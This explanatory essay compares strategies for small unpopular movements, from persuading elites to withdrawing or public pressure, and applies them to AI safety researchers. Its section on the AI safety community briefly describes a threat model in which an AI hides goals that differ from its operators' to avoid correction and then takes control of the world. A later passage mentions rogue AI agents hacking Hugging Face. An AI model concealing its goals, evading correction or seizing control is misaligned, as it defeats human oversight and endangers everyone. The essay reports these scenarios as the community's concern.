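# Persuading the powerful or keeping apart from them: strategies for small unpopular movements, and how far they apply to AI safety researchers

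## What choice does a small unpopular movement face?

A small movement that wants powerful people to behave differently can try to persuade them or take jobs among them. It can also refuse to work with them and set up its own institutions, or appeal to the public in the hope that voters and customers will force a change. Religious dissenters, early socialists and atomic scientists all faced some version of this choice. Researchers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control face it now, and some of them could earn very large salaries at the companies building such systems.

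*Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes one such decision. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon AI might transform the world and how badly that might go. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. He took the job although he believed that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

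Carlsmith's case for going to Anthropic was partly that a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as publishing credible evidence of danger from its own systems. He judged that Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighed what the company adds to the race between developers, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He added that a safety job could be worth taking even at a company that does harm on balance.

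Carlsmith also negotiated his terms. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he may write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can no longer do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He compromised more on money. Readers asked why someone who would help judge whether a model is safe should own shares that could lose much of their value if he called for a halt. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real but accepted the shares for the time being, partly for what he could donate and partly for the freedom and security the money would give him and his family.

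Other people with similar fears have chosen differently. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) features two of them, who attended a picnic in a park that the organiser had picked because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down an engineering job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit for a third of that. Elliot Callender had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI and was planning protests at the US Capitol.

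Carlsmith's move is an example of **elite persuasion**, which means seeking change by convincing or joining the people who already hold power, such as executives, ministers, officials and leading intellectuals. Callender relies on **public pressure**, which means mobilising voters, customers or protesters against those who hold power. Khoriaty's choice comes close to **withdrawal**, which means refusing to take office, employment or money from the powerful or to cooperate with them, often while building separate institutions. But his stated reason was the good he hoped to do elsewhere, and he voiced no objection to Amazon itself. Robert O'Callahan is a clearer case of withdrawal. The blogger thezvi reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already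 advancing too fast.

### Positions between joining and refusing

Most people who worry about AI fall somewhere between persuading elites and withdrawing from them. They differ in how much access they have to AI companies and how much freedom they give up to get it.

Employees have the most access to an AI company. *Should You Work at a Frontier AI Company?* (2023), a guide by 80,000 Hours for people choosing careers, lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators among the advantages of doing safety work inside. The drawbacks include limits on what an employee can publish, a financial stake in the company's success, and daily contact with colleagues who may take the danger less seriously. Jobs also differ, and a researcher looking for ways to control models does very different work from an engineer making them larger. 80,000 Hours says that the vast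 majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company and speed up the technology. Its rule of thumb is to avoid any work that has such acceleration as a primary effect, though it allows exceptions.

An outside adviser or evaluator has some of the access an employee has. The nonprofit METR tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its staff can examine systems closely without owning shares in the developer, but they depend on the developer for access, which may come with conditions. An open critic needs no such permission and can say anything in public, but has to argue from what the companies choose to disclose. The refuser goes furthest and accepts no salary, grants or invitations. Nobody can accuse refusers of having been bought, but they have no way to object in the meeting where the company decides whether to release a model.

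People at any point on this range can take part in public pressure. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which publicly calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed, he said he favoured the right kind of global prohibition but was unsure what kind of public support it should require.

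People can also move between working inside powerful institutions and working outside them during a career, though not always freely. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the nonprofit that METR grew out of, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who has worked at a frontier developer, especially if they still own shares in it. Someone who joins a company to learn how it works may therefore find it harder to act as a neutral judge of it later.

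### The AI safety community

The people at the picnic belong to the AI safety community, which is made up of researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In the scenario they describe most often, a company builds a system that is very good at getting things done but has different goals from its operators. The system may hide this difference so that nobody corrects it. It eventually takes control of the world, because doing so would help with almost any goal.

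Not everyone in the community accepts this story. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, found seven who believed it to some degree and two who explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. They also disagreed about strategy. Some thought it had been a mistake to support the leading AI companies, because they believed this had fed a race, while others thought it had been a mistake to advocate a pause in AI development. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions and did not ask everyone every question, so the numbers show the range of views but are weak evidence of how common each one is.

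The AI safety community grew up mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and whose writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew in many of today's researchers. A few academics gave the subject some standing. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment in 2003 about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum where some researchers still publish first.

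Money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. It began largely with malaria nets and deworming, and took up AI risk early. Its best-known funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, reported that the organisation had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to powerful AI.

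The AI safety community is still small. By one count, organisations that work on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar estimate for 2022 was about 400. Both figures involve a lot of guesswork. They may overcount staff at broad institutes where only some people work on catastrophic risk, and they miss academics who study AI safety without using the community's label. That omission matters more each year. In one tally of safety papers accepted at a set of research venues, organisations or funders from the dedicated safety field produced or funded 5 of 9 papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026.

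The biggest difference between this movement and others of its size is how close its members are to the companies they worry about. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues or partners who work either in the researcher's own office or at a frontier developer. METR's founder and several of its researchers previously worked at such companies. While Christiano worked in government, he was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. None of this shows bad faith, and Transformer's sources mostly thought people handled the conflicts honestly. But these ties mean that withdrawal could strain friendships as well as cost a salary, and that a member who wants to talk privately with somebody inside a company may well know whom to ask.

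### Three meanings of "unpopular"

A view can be unpopular because few people hold it, because many people dislike it, or because powerful people would lose something if it prevailed. A tactic that helps with one of these problems may be useless or harmful with another.

A movement whose view few people hold struggles to get attention. Most of the people it needs to reach have never considered the issue, so they have no opinion to overcome but also no reason to agree to a meeting. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, used to struggle to interest members of Congress. In September 2026, after rogue AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, about six members came through one of his meetings with urgent questions, according to his account as relayed by thezvi. Events can attract much of the attention such a movement needs, provided that someone is ready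 to explain them.

Dislike is harder to deal with, because people who have heard the view and recoiled from it will not be won over by hearing it again. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the AI safety community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Allies of a disliked movement harm their own reputations by associating with it, and publicity can make matters worse. Some specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the community was partly responsible for its poor reputation because it had pushed weird or extreme views. A disliked movement has reason to care about who speaks for it and in what tone, which an obscure one can mostly ignore.

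Better arguments may change nothing when the powerful have an interest against a view, since they can be convinced and still refuse to act. A chief executive who privately fears AI must still answer to investors and watch competitors. Other powerful people are not convinced and have the means to fight. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz set up with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to back candidates who favour AI and oppose those who want to regulate it. A movement facing such interests needs something to bargain with, such as votes, legal liability or skilled labour that the companies cannot easily replace. But the powerful need not all have the same interest. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of other AI companies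 called for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against one.

The AI safety community is small and unpopular in some senses but perhaps not in others. Few people work on the problem, and part of the academic world has long looked down on those who do. Yet in a national poll relayed by thezvi, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. If the poll is right, the main resistance to a proposal to slow it may come from vested interests rather than the public. Such a movement would gain little from making its proposal sound more moderate to the public. Its difficulty would be turning public agreement into something that a company or a government has to respect.

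### What would count as success

Movements that choose between these strategies also have different aims, so any judgement of their success depends on how it is measured. One measure is survival, meaning that the group keeps its members, money and beliefs. Another is acceptance, meaning that people outside the group adopt its ideas. The third, and the hardest to meet, is a change in what the powerful do.

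A movement can succeed at keeping its members, persuading outsiders or changing conduct, and still do badly at the other two. A sect may keep its members for centuries while converting almost nobody. Climate science won acceptance without a matching change in conduct; Krueger, in *Big Picture AI Safety*, pointed out that forty or fifty years of scientific consensus had still not produced effective joint action. Conduct can also change without a matching change in belief. While at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith studied the effects of its grants for campaigns that pressed companies to give up eggs from caged hens. He found it plausible that the grants had played an important role in a massive moral achievement that the world had largely failed to notice. Companies can change what they buy without many of their customers adopting the campaigners' view of chickens.

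If success means survival, the AI safety community is thriving. Its workforce nearly tripled in three years, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains new researchers, rose about twentyfold over a similar period, according to Transformer. Acceptance has grown too, and Saphra calls safety a very hot topic among computer science students. The community's effect on companies' conduct is much harder to judge, because a company that adopts a safety measure might have adopted it anyway, for commercial reasons or out of fear of the law.

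Accepting a movement's ideas can also make the powerful less likely to change their conduct. Transformer accuses the heads of AI companies of "safety-washing", by which it means warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then arguing that they must build it quickly, before somebody less careful does. If that is right, the movement's central idea has become a reason to go ahead. An executive who believes every word of the warning may still draw this conclusion, so one has to look at what the powerful build, and how fast, as well as whether they agree with the movement.

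How a movement measures success also depends on how much time it expects to have. A religious community that expects the world to continue can count its own survival as success and leave persuasion to later generations. Many AI safety researchers expect that AI more capable than any human will disrupt or destroy human life within a decade, perhaps sooner. For them, a movement would have failed if it kept its members and principles through those years but the AI companies carried on as before.

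## What are the main arguments for persuading the powerful and for keeping apart?

Most writers on this choice borrow their terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called **exit**, or stay and complain, which he called **voice**. A shopper who dislikes a brand usually buys another one, while a citizen who dislikes a law usually has to argue, vote or protest. Hirschman wanted to know which response would make the people in charge do better, and much of his book is about how the two affect each other.

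### How leaving affects complaining

A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, because managers have a reason to listen to someone whose departure would hurt them. Joe Carlsmith has this leverage at Anthropic if his managers know that losing his freedom to write in public might make him leave. The threat works only if managers believe it and expect to miss the person who goes, so a worker who is free to leave but can be replaced in a week has very little to bargain with. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* puts this idea into game theory, with leaders who can prevent a damaging departure by changing their policy.

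But leaving can also deprive an organisation of its best critics. The people who notice a decline first and mind it most are often those who would complain most effectively, and if leaving is easy they go before they have complained much. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which did not improve despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to the roads, and those who stayed were the least likely to complain. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing customers put little pressure on it. Hirschman saw the same danger in public schools when demanding parents move their children to private ones. In such cases, he wrote, exit did nothing to improve the service while voice was "fatally weakened".

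His theory therefore favours critics who could leave but have not yet done so. Loyalty matters because it keeps them from leaving before they have tried complaining.

Later writers have disagreed about how much leaving harms the critics who stay. Some concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa disputes this in *Taking Voice Seriously*. He argues that people who find it hard to leave have more reason to organise, and that a group that complains together can tell those in charge things they would not learn from a string of departures. The political theorist Brito Vieira points out that rulers can use exit for their own ends. When China lets a prominent dissident go abroad, it gets rid of a critic and deprives the remaining dissidents of a leader.

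Hirschman later studied a case in which exit and voice helped each other. In East Germany in 1989, the flight of citizens to the West discredited the government and encouraged those at home to speak up. Some demonstrators chanted that they wanted out, others that they were staying, and often the same people chanted both. Exit probably helped voice there, unlike on the Nigerian railway, because everyone could see who was leaving and why. In his 1970 book, Hirschman had already contrasted the Europeans who settled America, with no thought of improving the countries they left, with the hippies of the 1960s, who dropped out so conspicuously that he thought their exit came close to voice. By the same reasoning, a resignation with a public explanation is closer to voice than a quiet move to another job.

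### The officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

The same book contains the best-known warning to people who stay inside an institution to change it. Hirschman was struck by how rarely American officials resigned in protest, even over the Vietnam War. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former government specialist on East Asia, of how Lyndon Johnson's administration treated its doubters. Johnson is supposed to have greeted one of them, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Another, the under secretary of state George Ball, opposed sending more troops, and his colleagues regularly invited him to put his case. Ball could then feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues could feel that they had considered the alternative, while the war kept growing.

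Hirschman thought this treatment made the doubters harmless. Once everyone knows what a critic will say, they can discount it before he speaks. A critic who accepts the role of official doubter also shows that he will not resign, and so gives up his strongest means of influence.

The officials answered that somebody worse would take their place if they left. Hirschman noticed that this argument grows stronger as the institution becomes more dangerous, so nobody can use it to decide when to leave. He thought most people who used it were excusing their own opportunism. But he grudgingly admitted that it might hold for a state that could cause a catastrophe, since the world would need some sensible people still inside when the crisis came.

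The case for staying therefore depends on the insider acting when it matters, but years of keeping quiet are poor practice for that. Hirschman observed something similar in immigrants to the United States: those who had given up a lot to get in put off admitting that anything was wrong. Somebody who has given up friends or a reputation to take a job may do the same. One remedy is to write down in advance what would be a reason to resign, and to show it to someone outside.

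The best reply to Hirschman is that nobody knows whether resignations would have worked any better. Polite dissent over Vietnam failed, but Ball left in 1966 without a public protest, so the case doesn't show what resigning in public protest in 1965 would have done.

### The case for convincing elites

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for persuading an elite, by which he meant intellectuals rather than ministers. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949) he called them "secondhand dealers in ideas", meaning teachers, journalists, broadcasters, clergy and others who pass on ideas they did not invent. They decide which theories reach the public and whether to present them sympathetically. His evidence was the success of his socialist opponents. Socialism, he claimed, had "never and nowhere been at first a working-class movement". Theorists had built it from abstract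 ideas, and intellectuals had worked for a long time to persuade workers to adopt it. Socialist ideals began to determine policy only after they had governed the thinking of the more active intellectuals for years. On this argument, a small group opposed to socialism should convert the intellectuals and expect politics to follow a generation or so later.

Hayek recommended persuading intellectuals but staying out of office, which is close to withdrawing from government. In the essay's closing passage, reprinted in Liberty Matters (2015), an online forum on the history of liberty, he asked for thinkers who would work for an ideal even if it had little chance of success soon. They should have the "courage to be Utopian" and leave compromise to the politicians. The Mont Pelerin Society, an international association of free-market thinkers that he founded in 1947, put his plan into practice.

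His argument requires intellectuals to have real influence over events and the movement to have decades to spare. That influence is hard to establish from his example, socialism, because he chose a doctrine that had succeeded. We would also need to count the doctrines that became fashionable among intellectuals and changed nothing. Socialism also spread while industrial workers were forming unions and gaining the vote, which gave politicians reasons to listen that had little to do with intellectuals.

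Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, similarly concluded from modern data that activists should concentrate on converting the rich. The data came from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who had compared what Americans at different incomes told pollsters about proposed policies with what the government then did. When the well-off disagreed with people on middle or low incomes, the outcome tended to follow the wishes of the well-off and to bear almost no relation to what the others wanted.

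This inference assumes that the rich get their way because of what they believe, so that new beliefs would bring new policies. They might instead get their way because politicians and donors share the same interests, in which case a rich person who came to support a policy against those interests would lose influence. Other political scientists have also questioned how much more influence the rich have than the middle class. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed Gilens's data and found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. Gilens's well-off Americans were also those around the ninetieth percentile of income, a group that includes many dentists and middle managers, so persuading them would be more like running a mass campaign than meeting a few people in private.

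The historian Stephen Davies is a critic of elite persuasion, but *Converting The Prince?*, his contribution to the same 2015 debate, gives one of the better examples of elite opinion making a difference, the rise and fall of witch hunting. In the high Middle Ages educated people mostly dismissed witchcraft as a popular superstition. In the later fifteenth century many of them came to believe that witches were in league with Satan, and magistrates began to take accusations seriously. The trials ended in the early eighteenth century because the people who ran the courts changed their minds again, although ordinary people went on believing in witches long afterwards.

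The example also suggests that powerful people may reject a sound argument because accepting it would mean giving up too much else that they believe. Sceptics such as Johann Weyer and Reginald Scot had attacked the witch trials in the sixteenth century, with almost no success. Davies explains that, by the standards of the time, their readers could not accept the criticism without also giving up beliefs that they thought essential to Christianity.

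### Why powerful converts may disappoint

Davies accepts that elites have more influence than other people, and that persuading them can change a particular policy in the short run or help officials resist a bad popular demand. But he gives two reasons for doubting that persuasion can bring about large and lasting change.

One argument for keeping apart is that elites are small, organised groups, in which interests count for more, relative to ideas, than they do among the general public. An elite tends to adopt an idea when it is convenient, and to apply it in a form that suits itself. Its interests can also shift much faster than public opinion, and such a shift undoes the work of persuasion. The charge of "safety-washing" against the heads of AI companies is a complaint of this kind.

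His other reason is that the climate of opinion prevents even powerful people from doing what they think is right. Many leading Americans, he says, privately think that spending on entitlements is unsustainable, but they can do nothing about it because most voters believe in entitlements. Davies concludes that a movement has to change society's basic beliefs, and that the best way is to campaign on a single issue that challenges them. Campaigners against slavery, for example, also spread the idea that all people have equal moral worth, and many early feminists came out of that movement.

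The objection about interests is strongest where the elite would lose money or power, and weak where they would lose little, as with the judges who stopped trying witches. The objection about public opinion applies only where the public disagrees with the reform. It also depends on public opinion being separate from the elite. Liberty Matters' *Subverting the Prince* (2015), a reply in the same debate, holds that ruling groups spread the beliefs that keep them in power, usually through state schools. If so, converting the elite might eventually change public opinion as well, but the elite would have a strong interest in never being converted.

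Sometimes an emergency weakens those interests. According to Econlib's *Ideas Matter*, Milton Friedman used to say that free-market economists influenced politicians only in times of crisis. Politicians ignored their proposals for years, until a crisis made them desperate for a solution. On this view, years of apparent failure are part of the method, provided the movement has a workable plan ready and knows the people who will need it. The claim is hard to test, because any ignored advocate can say that the crisis has not come yet.

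### How institutions absorb their critics

The powerful may also change a movement that gains access to them. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the best-known description of this process in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. He defined **co-optation** as bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to ward off threats to its stability. The outsiders may receive only a title and a share of the blame, or they may gain real power, often without public acknowledgement.

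In Selznick's own case, the Authority shared real power. To protect themselves, its leaders left the farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their allies, which could otherwise have made a great deal of trouble, and got local support in return. But the colleges favoured better-off farmers, and their influence changed the Authority's policies. It came to oppose another federal agency that was trying to help poor farmers.

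People often cite co-optation as a reason never to accept a position in a powerful organisation, on the premise that the newcomer will get the position without the power. The Tennessee case suggests that this premise is likely to fail when newcomers have independent support. The colleges could change the Authority because they had their own staff, their own farmers and their own friends in Congress, and kept them after joining. A lone adviser who depends on the organisation for a salary has no comparable support and can expect to get only the title.

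Hirschman described how the powerful can weaken a group by absorbing its most able members. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, upper-class families sometimes adopted promising children from lower classes. He thought that doing this systematically could make the upper class more secure than rigid separation would, because it took away the people most able to lead a revolt. Advocates of black power in the 1960s objected to token integration for the same reason. They said it raised a few talented individuals and left the rest of the group where it was, with fewer leaders. On this view, someone who takes a job with the powerful gains a voice there but exits their own movement. Hirschman replied that disadvantaged groups have usually risen through a mixture of individual success and collective effort. A movement can therefore send some people inside without weakening itself, as long as enough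 able ones stay out.

### The case for keeping apart

The American essayist Albert Jay Nock made a famous case for ignoring both the elite and the public. In his 1936 Atlantic Monthly essay *Isaiah's Job*, he retold the story of the prophet whom God sends to warn Judah. God tells Isaiah that the officials and intellectuals will sneer at him and the masses will not listen. When Isaiah asks why he should bother, God replies that there is a Remnant, a scattered minority who can understand his message and live by it. They need encouragement now because they will have to build a new society after the present one collapses.

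Nock's main argument is that a preacher who wants a large congregation, or a reformer who wants many converts, has to simplify and sweeten his message until little of it is left. The masses then hear nothing that might change them, and the Remnant, the small audience he could have helped, notice that the message has been watered down and turn away. The argument seems to apply equally well to a reformer who softens his views to please ministers or executives.

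In Nock's account, a prophet who serves the Remnant speaks in public but doesn't try to attract anyone. He can never find out how many followers he has. Elijah believed that he was the only one left, and God told him that there were seven thousand others. But Nock was certain that the Remnant "will find you". He also described how an idea can lodge in someone's mind, lie there for years and come back as if it were the person's own, so that nobody can trace its source.

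This argument gives a movement good reason not to dilute its message but little reason to expect results. It depends on the Remnant existing, finding the prophet without help, and having a society left to rebuild. Nock's only evidence for these is scripture and an appeal to common experience. Since the prophet can never count his followers, no amount of failure could show him that he was wrong. One contributor to Liberty Matters (2015) kept the useful part of Nock's idea. He thought it essential to gather a community that sets its own rules of discussion, even though this excludes some people. But he insisted that the community "cannot and must not remain a self-conscious remnant" and must also argue with the wider academic world.

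### Rothbard's comparison

Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, compared several of these strategies in *Concepts of the Role of Intellectuals in Social Change Toward Laissez Faire* (1990). He asked how earlier advocates of minimal government had hoped to achieve it, and complained that his own movement spent about a tenth of its energy on strategy and the rest on theory.

Rothbard first considered retreat. The fourth-century BC Taoist Chuang-tzu refused to become a king's chief minister. He compared the post to the life of a sacrificial ox, which priests feed well and dress in fine cloth for years. When they lead it to the altar, it is too late for the ox to change places with a pig. Rothbard admired the refusal but thought the Taoists had retreated because they despaired of changing anything. He concluded that retreat might console people but offered "no strategy whatever" for successful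 change.

He criticised attempts to convert rulers almost as harshly. Archbishop Fénelon became tutor to the grandson of Louis XIV and won him over to free trade and peace. The grandson became heir to the throne in 1711 but died of measles in 1712. Anne Robert Jacques Turgot rose through the royal administration and became finance minister in 1774. He freed the grain trade and tried to abolish forced labour on the roads. Aristocrats opposed him because they would have to pay more tax. So did an old ally who now ran the roads department and found that it needed the cheap labour. Turgot lost his post in 1776, and his opponents promptly reversed his reforms.

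Rothbard took three lessons from these failures. A plan that rests on one person ends when that person dies or loses office. A king may gain more by exploiting his subjects than by freeing them, so his conversion is never secure. And even if a king is sincerely converted, the public remains unconvinced. The best reply is that a movement can reduce these risks by persuading many people instead of one and by quickly turning each success into law. A prince's death from measles also tells us little about whether tutoring princes is a good strategy. Rothbard believed that the French reformers might have steered the Revolution towards liberty if they had built a mass movement, but this is speculation.

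Rothbard thought the most promising approach was a small, disciplined group that educates and leads a larger public. His example was James Mill, who converted most of the ten to twenty Radicals who sat in the British Parliament in the 1830s. Mill's great success was the Reform Act of 1832, which gave many middle-class men the vote. According to Rothbard, Mill's circle used friendly newspapers to persuade the government that a revolution would break out if the bill failed, though they knew this was untrue. Some of the danger was real, since there were serious riots in Bristol and Nottingham in 1831. The episode is also weak support for mass movements, because the Radicals won by frightening a few ministers.

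Rothbard acknowledged that such groups attract humourless fanatics, follow a leader uncritically and talk themselves into lying for the cause. Mill's group also refused to join the successful campaign for free trade in the 1840s because its members thought the campaign too middle-class, and the group soon broke up.

Rothbard discussed one further strategy, which is easy to confuse with retreat. Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French law student, argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall if they stopped obeying and paying him. A hermit leaves the ruler as strong as before, whereas La Boétie wanted people to withhold what the ruler needed. Rothbard thought that this had rarely worked, and named Gandhi's movement in India and the general strike against the Shah of Iran as the only revolutions that had largely succeeded by it. La Boétie himself never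 published the essay and became a royal judge. Others printed it after his death, and it later influenced Tolstoy, whose writing influenced Gandhi. It is an excellent example of what Nock described, an idea reaching the right readers, though this took more than three hundred years.

### When each strategy should be expected to work

If these arguments are right, each strategy should succeed under some conditions and fail under others.

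- Elite persuasion should work when the movement asks for something specific that costs the powerful little, or when a crisis has made them look for new ideas. Public opinion must leave them room to act, and the change must be able to outlast the people who made it.
- Working inside an institution should help when the insider would be hard to replace, has decided beforehand what would justify resigning, and has support outside that does not depend on the employer.
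- Withdrawal into separate institutions should preserve a group and its ideas if it can pay its own way and recruit new members. It should influence others only if the group keeps arguing with them and has time to wait.
- Refusal to cooperate should change what the powerful do if they need what the refusers withhold and cannot get it elsewhere. This usually means that many people have to refuse at once, and say why.
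- Public pressure should work best when a campaign has one clear demand, and when the powerful would lose votes, money or office by ignoring it.

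## What do experiments and economic models show about small minorities?

Hayek and Nock argued from history and scripture about how a few people might change many others' minds. Psychologists have since tested a narrower version of the question on volunteers, and physicists and economists have modeled it. The experiments are most useful for judging when a minority can change opinions or habits. The economic models are about what happens when people refuse to do business with a company.

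### Two people who called blue slides green

In 1969 Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed slides to groups of six people and asked them to name the colour. The slides were all blue and differed only in brightness. Four people in each group were ordinary volunteers. The other two secretly worked for the researchers and called the slides green. Everyone had first passed a colour vision test, so the volunteers could not attribute the wrong answers to colour blindness.

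*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that when the confederates said "green" every time, the volunteers did so in 8.42% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in a control group that answered in private. When the confederates said "green" on only two thirds of the slides, the figure fell to 1.25%, which was not reliably different from the control group. Majorities had much more influence in a 1976 version of the experiment, where four consistent confederates facing two volunteers got 40.16% green answers, while two confederates facing four volunteers got 10.07%.

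Moscovici was more interested in a second test, which the volunteers took alone, naming the colours of disks that ranged from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent pair were more likely to call a disk green, especially if they had never given in during the first test. Moscovici called this conversion. He thought people go along with a majority to avoid standing out, without thinking much about the slide itself. A stubborn minority, in his view, makes them look again, and they may change their minds in private while still refusing to side with it in public.

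The evidence for this was weaker than it first appeared. In *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) acknowledged that the volunteers might have just picked up the word "green". They tried to rule this out by testing afterimages, the colours people see on a white screen after looking at a coloured slide. The afterimages shifted towards those a green slide would leave, but only when the researchers had told volunteers that few people shared the confederate's view. Other psychologists could not reproduce this difference. In *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, Martin ran five experiments and found shifts with majorities as well as minorities. He suspected that any odd answer made people look harder at the slide, which did let through some green light. When he used a purer blue slide, the afterimages moved the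 other way.

Conversion has held up better for attitudes than for eyesight. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises a 1994 synthesis by Wendy Wood and colleagues of 97 experiments on minority influence. Minorities had more effect on what people thought in private, or about related questions, than on what they would openly agree to. But majorities changed private opinions too, which Moscovici's theory had not predicted. In one example of an indirect effect, students read a minority's proposal for a compulsory final exam, which they disliked. Those who had to think of both good and bad consequences did not become more favourable to the exam, but they did to other ways of making the course harder.

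Private agreement has limited value to a movement that needs action soon, because an official who has been persuaded but does not want to be seen agreeing with the movement will probably vote as before.

A minority can lose even its private influence if people can easily explain its view as a mistake. Gabriel Mugny ran an experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines and heard others give wrong answers. In the ordinary version, a minority changed participants' private judgements. When he told participants beforehand that the task involved optical illusions, the minority changed neither their public nor their private answers, while the majority changed both. Academics who regard the AI safety community as "very fringe" can explain away its warnings in a similar way. But Wood and colleagues note that experimenters often define minorities as people with no special competence or status.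 Many AI safety researchers are experts on the systems they warn about, so these experiments may underestimate how persuasive they could be.

Mugny also studied tone by giving people texts from groups such as ecologists and opponents of the military, varying only how uncompromising the slogans were. A group might declare itself "absolutely" or "rather" in favour of something. Readers thought both versions equally consistent, but the flexible version won more open agreement. In a few other studies, a minority that seemed dogmatic pushed people away from its position. Mugny concluded that a minority should stand firm against those in power, so that the public sees it as a real alternative, but be more accommodating towards the public. The experiments better support the advice about the public, because they measured the attitudes of readers and not of anyone in power.

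A minority may be useful even when it is wrong. Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler asked groups to find a simple figure hidden in more complicated ones. People who heard two dissenters were less likely to copy the answers they heard than people who heard a majority of four, but they found more correct answers that nobody had mentioned, whether or not the dissenters were right. This is a reason to include a critic in a group's discussions, though the critic's colleagues may not use what they notice. For example, the officials who listened to George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War continued it.

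### How large a minority has to be

In these experiments, the confederates made up a third of the group. Other researchers have asked how small a **committed minority** can be and still win over everyone else. A committed minority is a subgroup that keeps its position whatever the majority does.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) gives a much-quoted answer of 10%, based on a mathematical model of very simple conversations. Everyone starts with opinion B except the committed minority, who hold opinion A and never change. At each step, one person, chosen at random, states an opinion to another. Someone who holds B and hears A then holds both opinions. If that person hears A again, they drop B, but if B comes up first, they drop A. Roughly, a convert has to hear the new opinion twice without hearing the old one in between.

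When the minority is small, most people who pick up A soon talk to a supporter of B and drop it again. The population gets stuck, with about 65% still holding only B even when the minority is just below the threshold. It can escape only through a very unlikely run of chance events, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the population's size. Above the threshold, the time grows only logarithmically, so doubling the population adds a fixed delay. *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) puts the threshold at 9.79% in the version where anyone can talk to anyone.

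Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where the researchers worked, announced the result in a press release, *Minority Rules* (2011). In it, one of them said that above 10% an idea "spreads like flame", and compared the process to the fall of dictators in Tunisia and Egypt. The model is a poor match for a revolution. Xie and colleagues wrote that it suits situations in which people risk little by changing their opinion, whereas people who turned against those dictators could go to prison.

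The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts it anywhere between 10% and 40% if people differ in how committed they are. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) found that committed activists who talk more than other people need far smaller numbers, but that partisan divisions make their task harder. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) used a different kind of model, in which 1% of the population could affect the whole, but a committed minority had negligible influence while a strong consensus lasted. This resembles Milton Friedman's view that politicians take up unpopular ideas only in a crisis, although a model of this kind can't confirm it.

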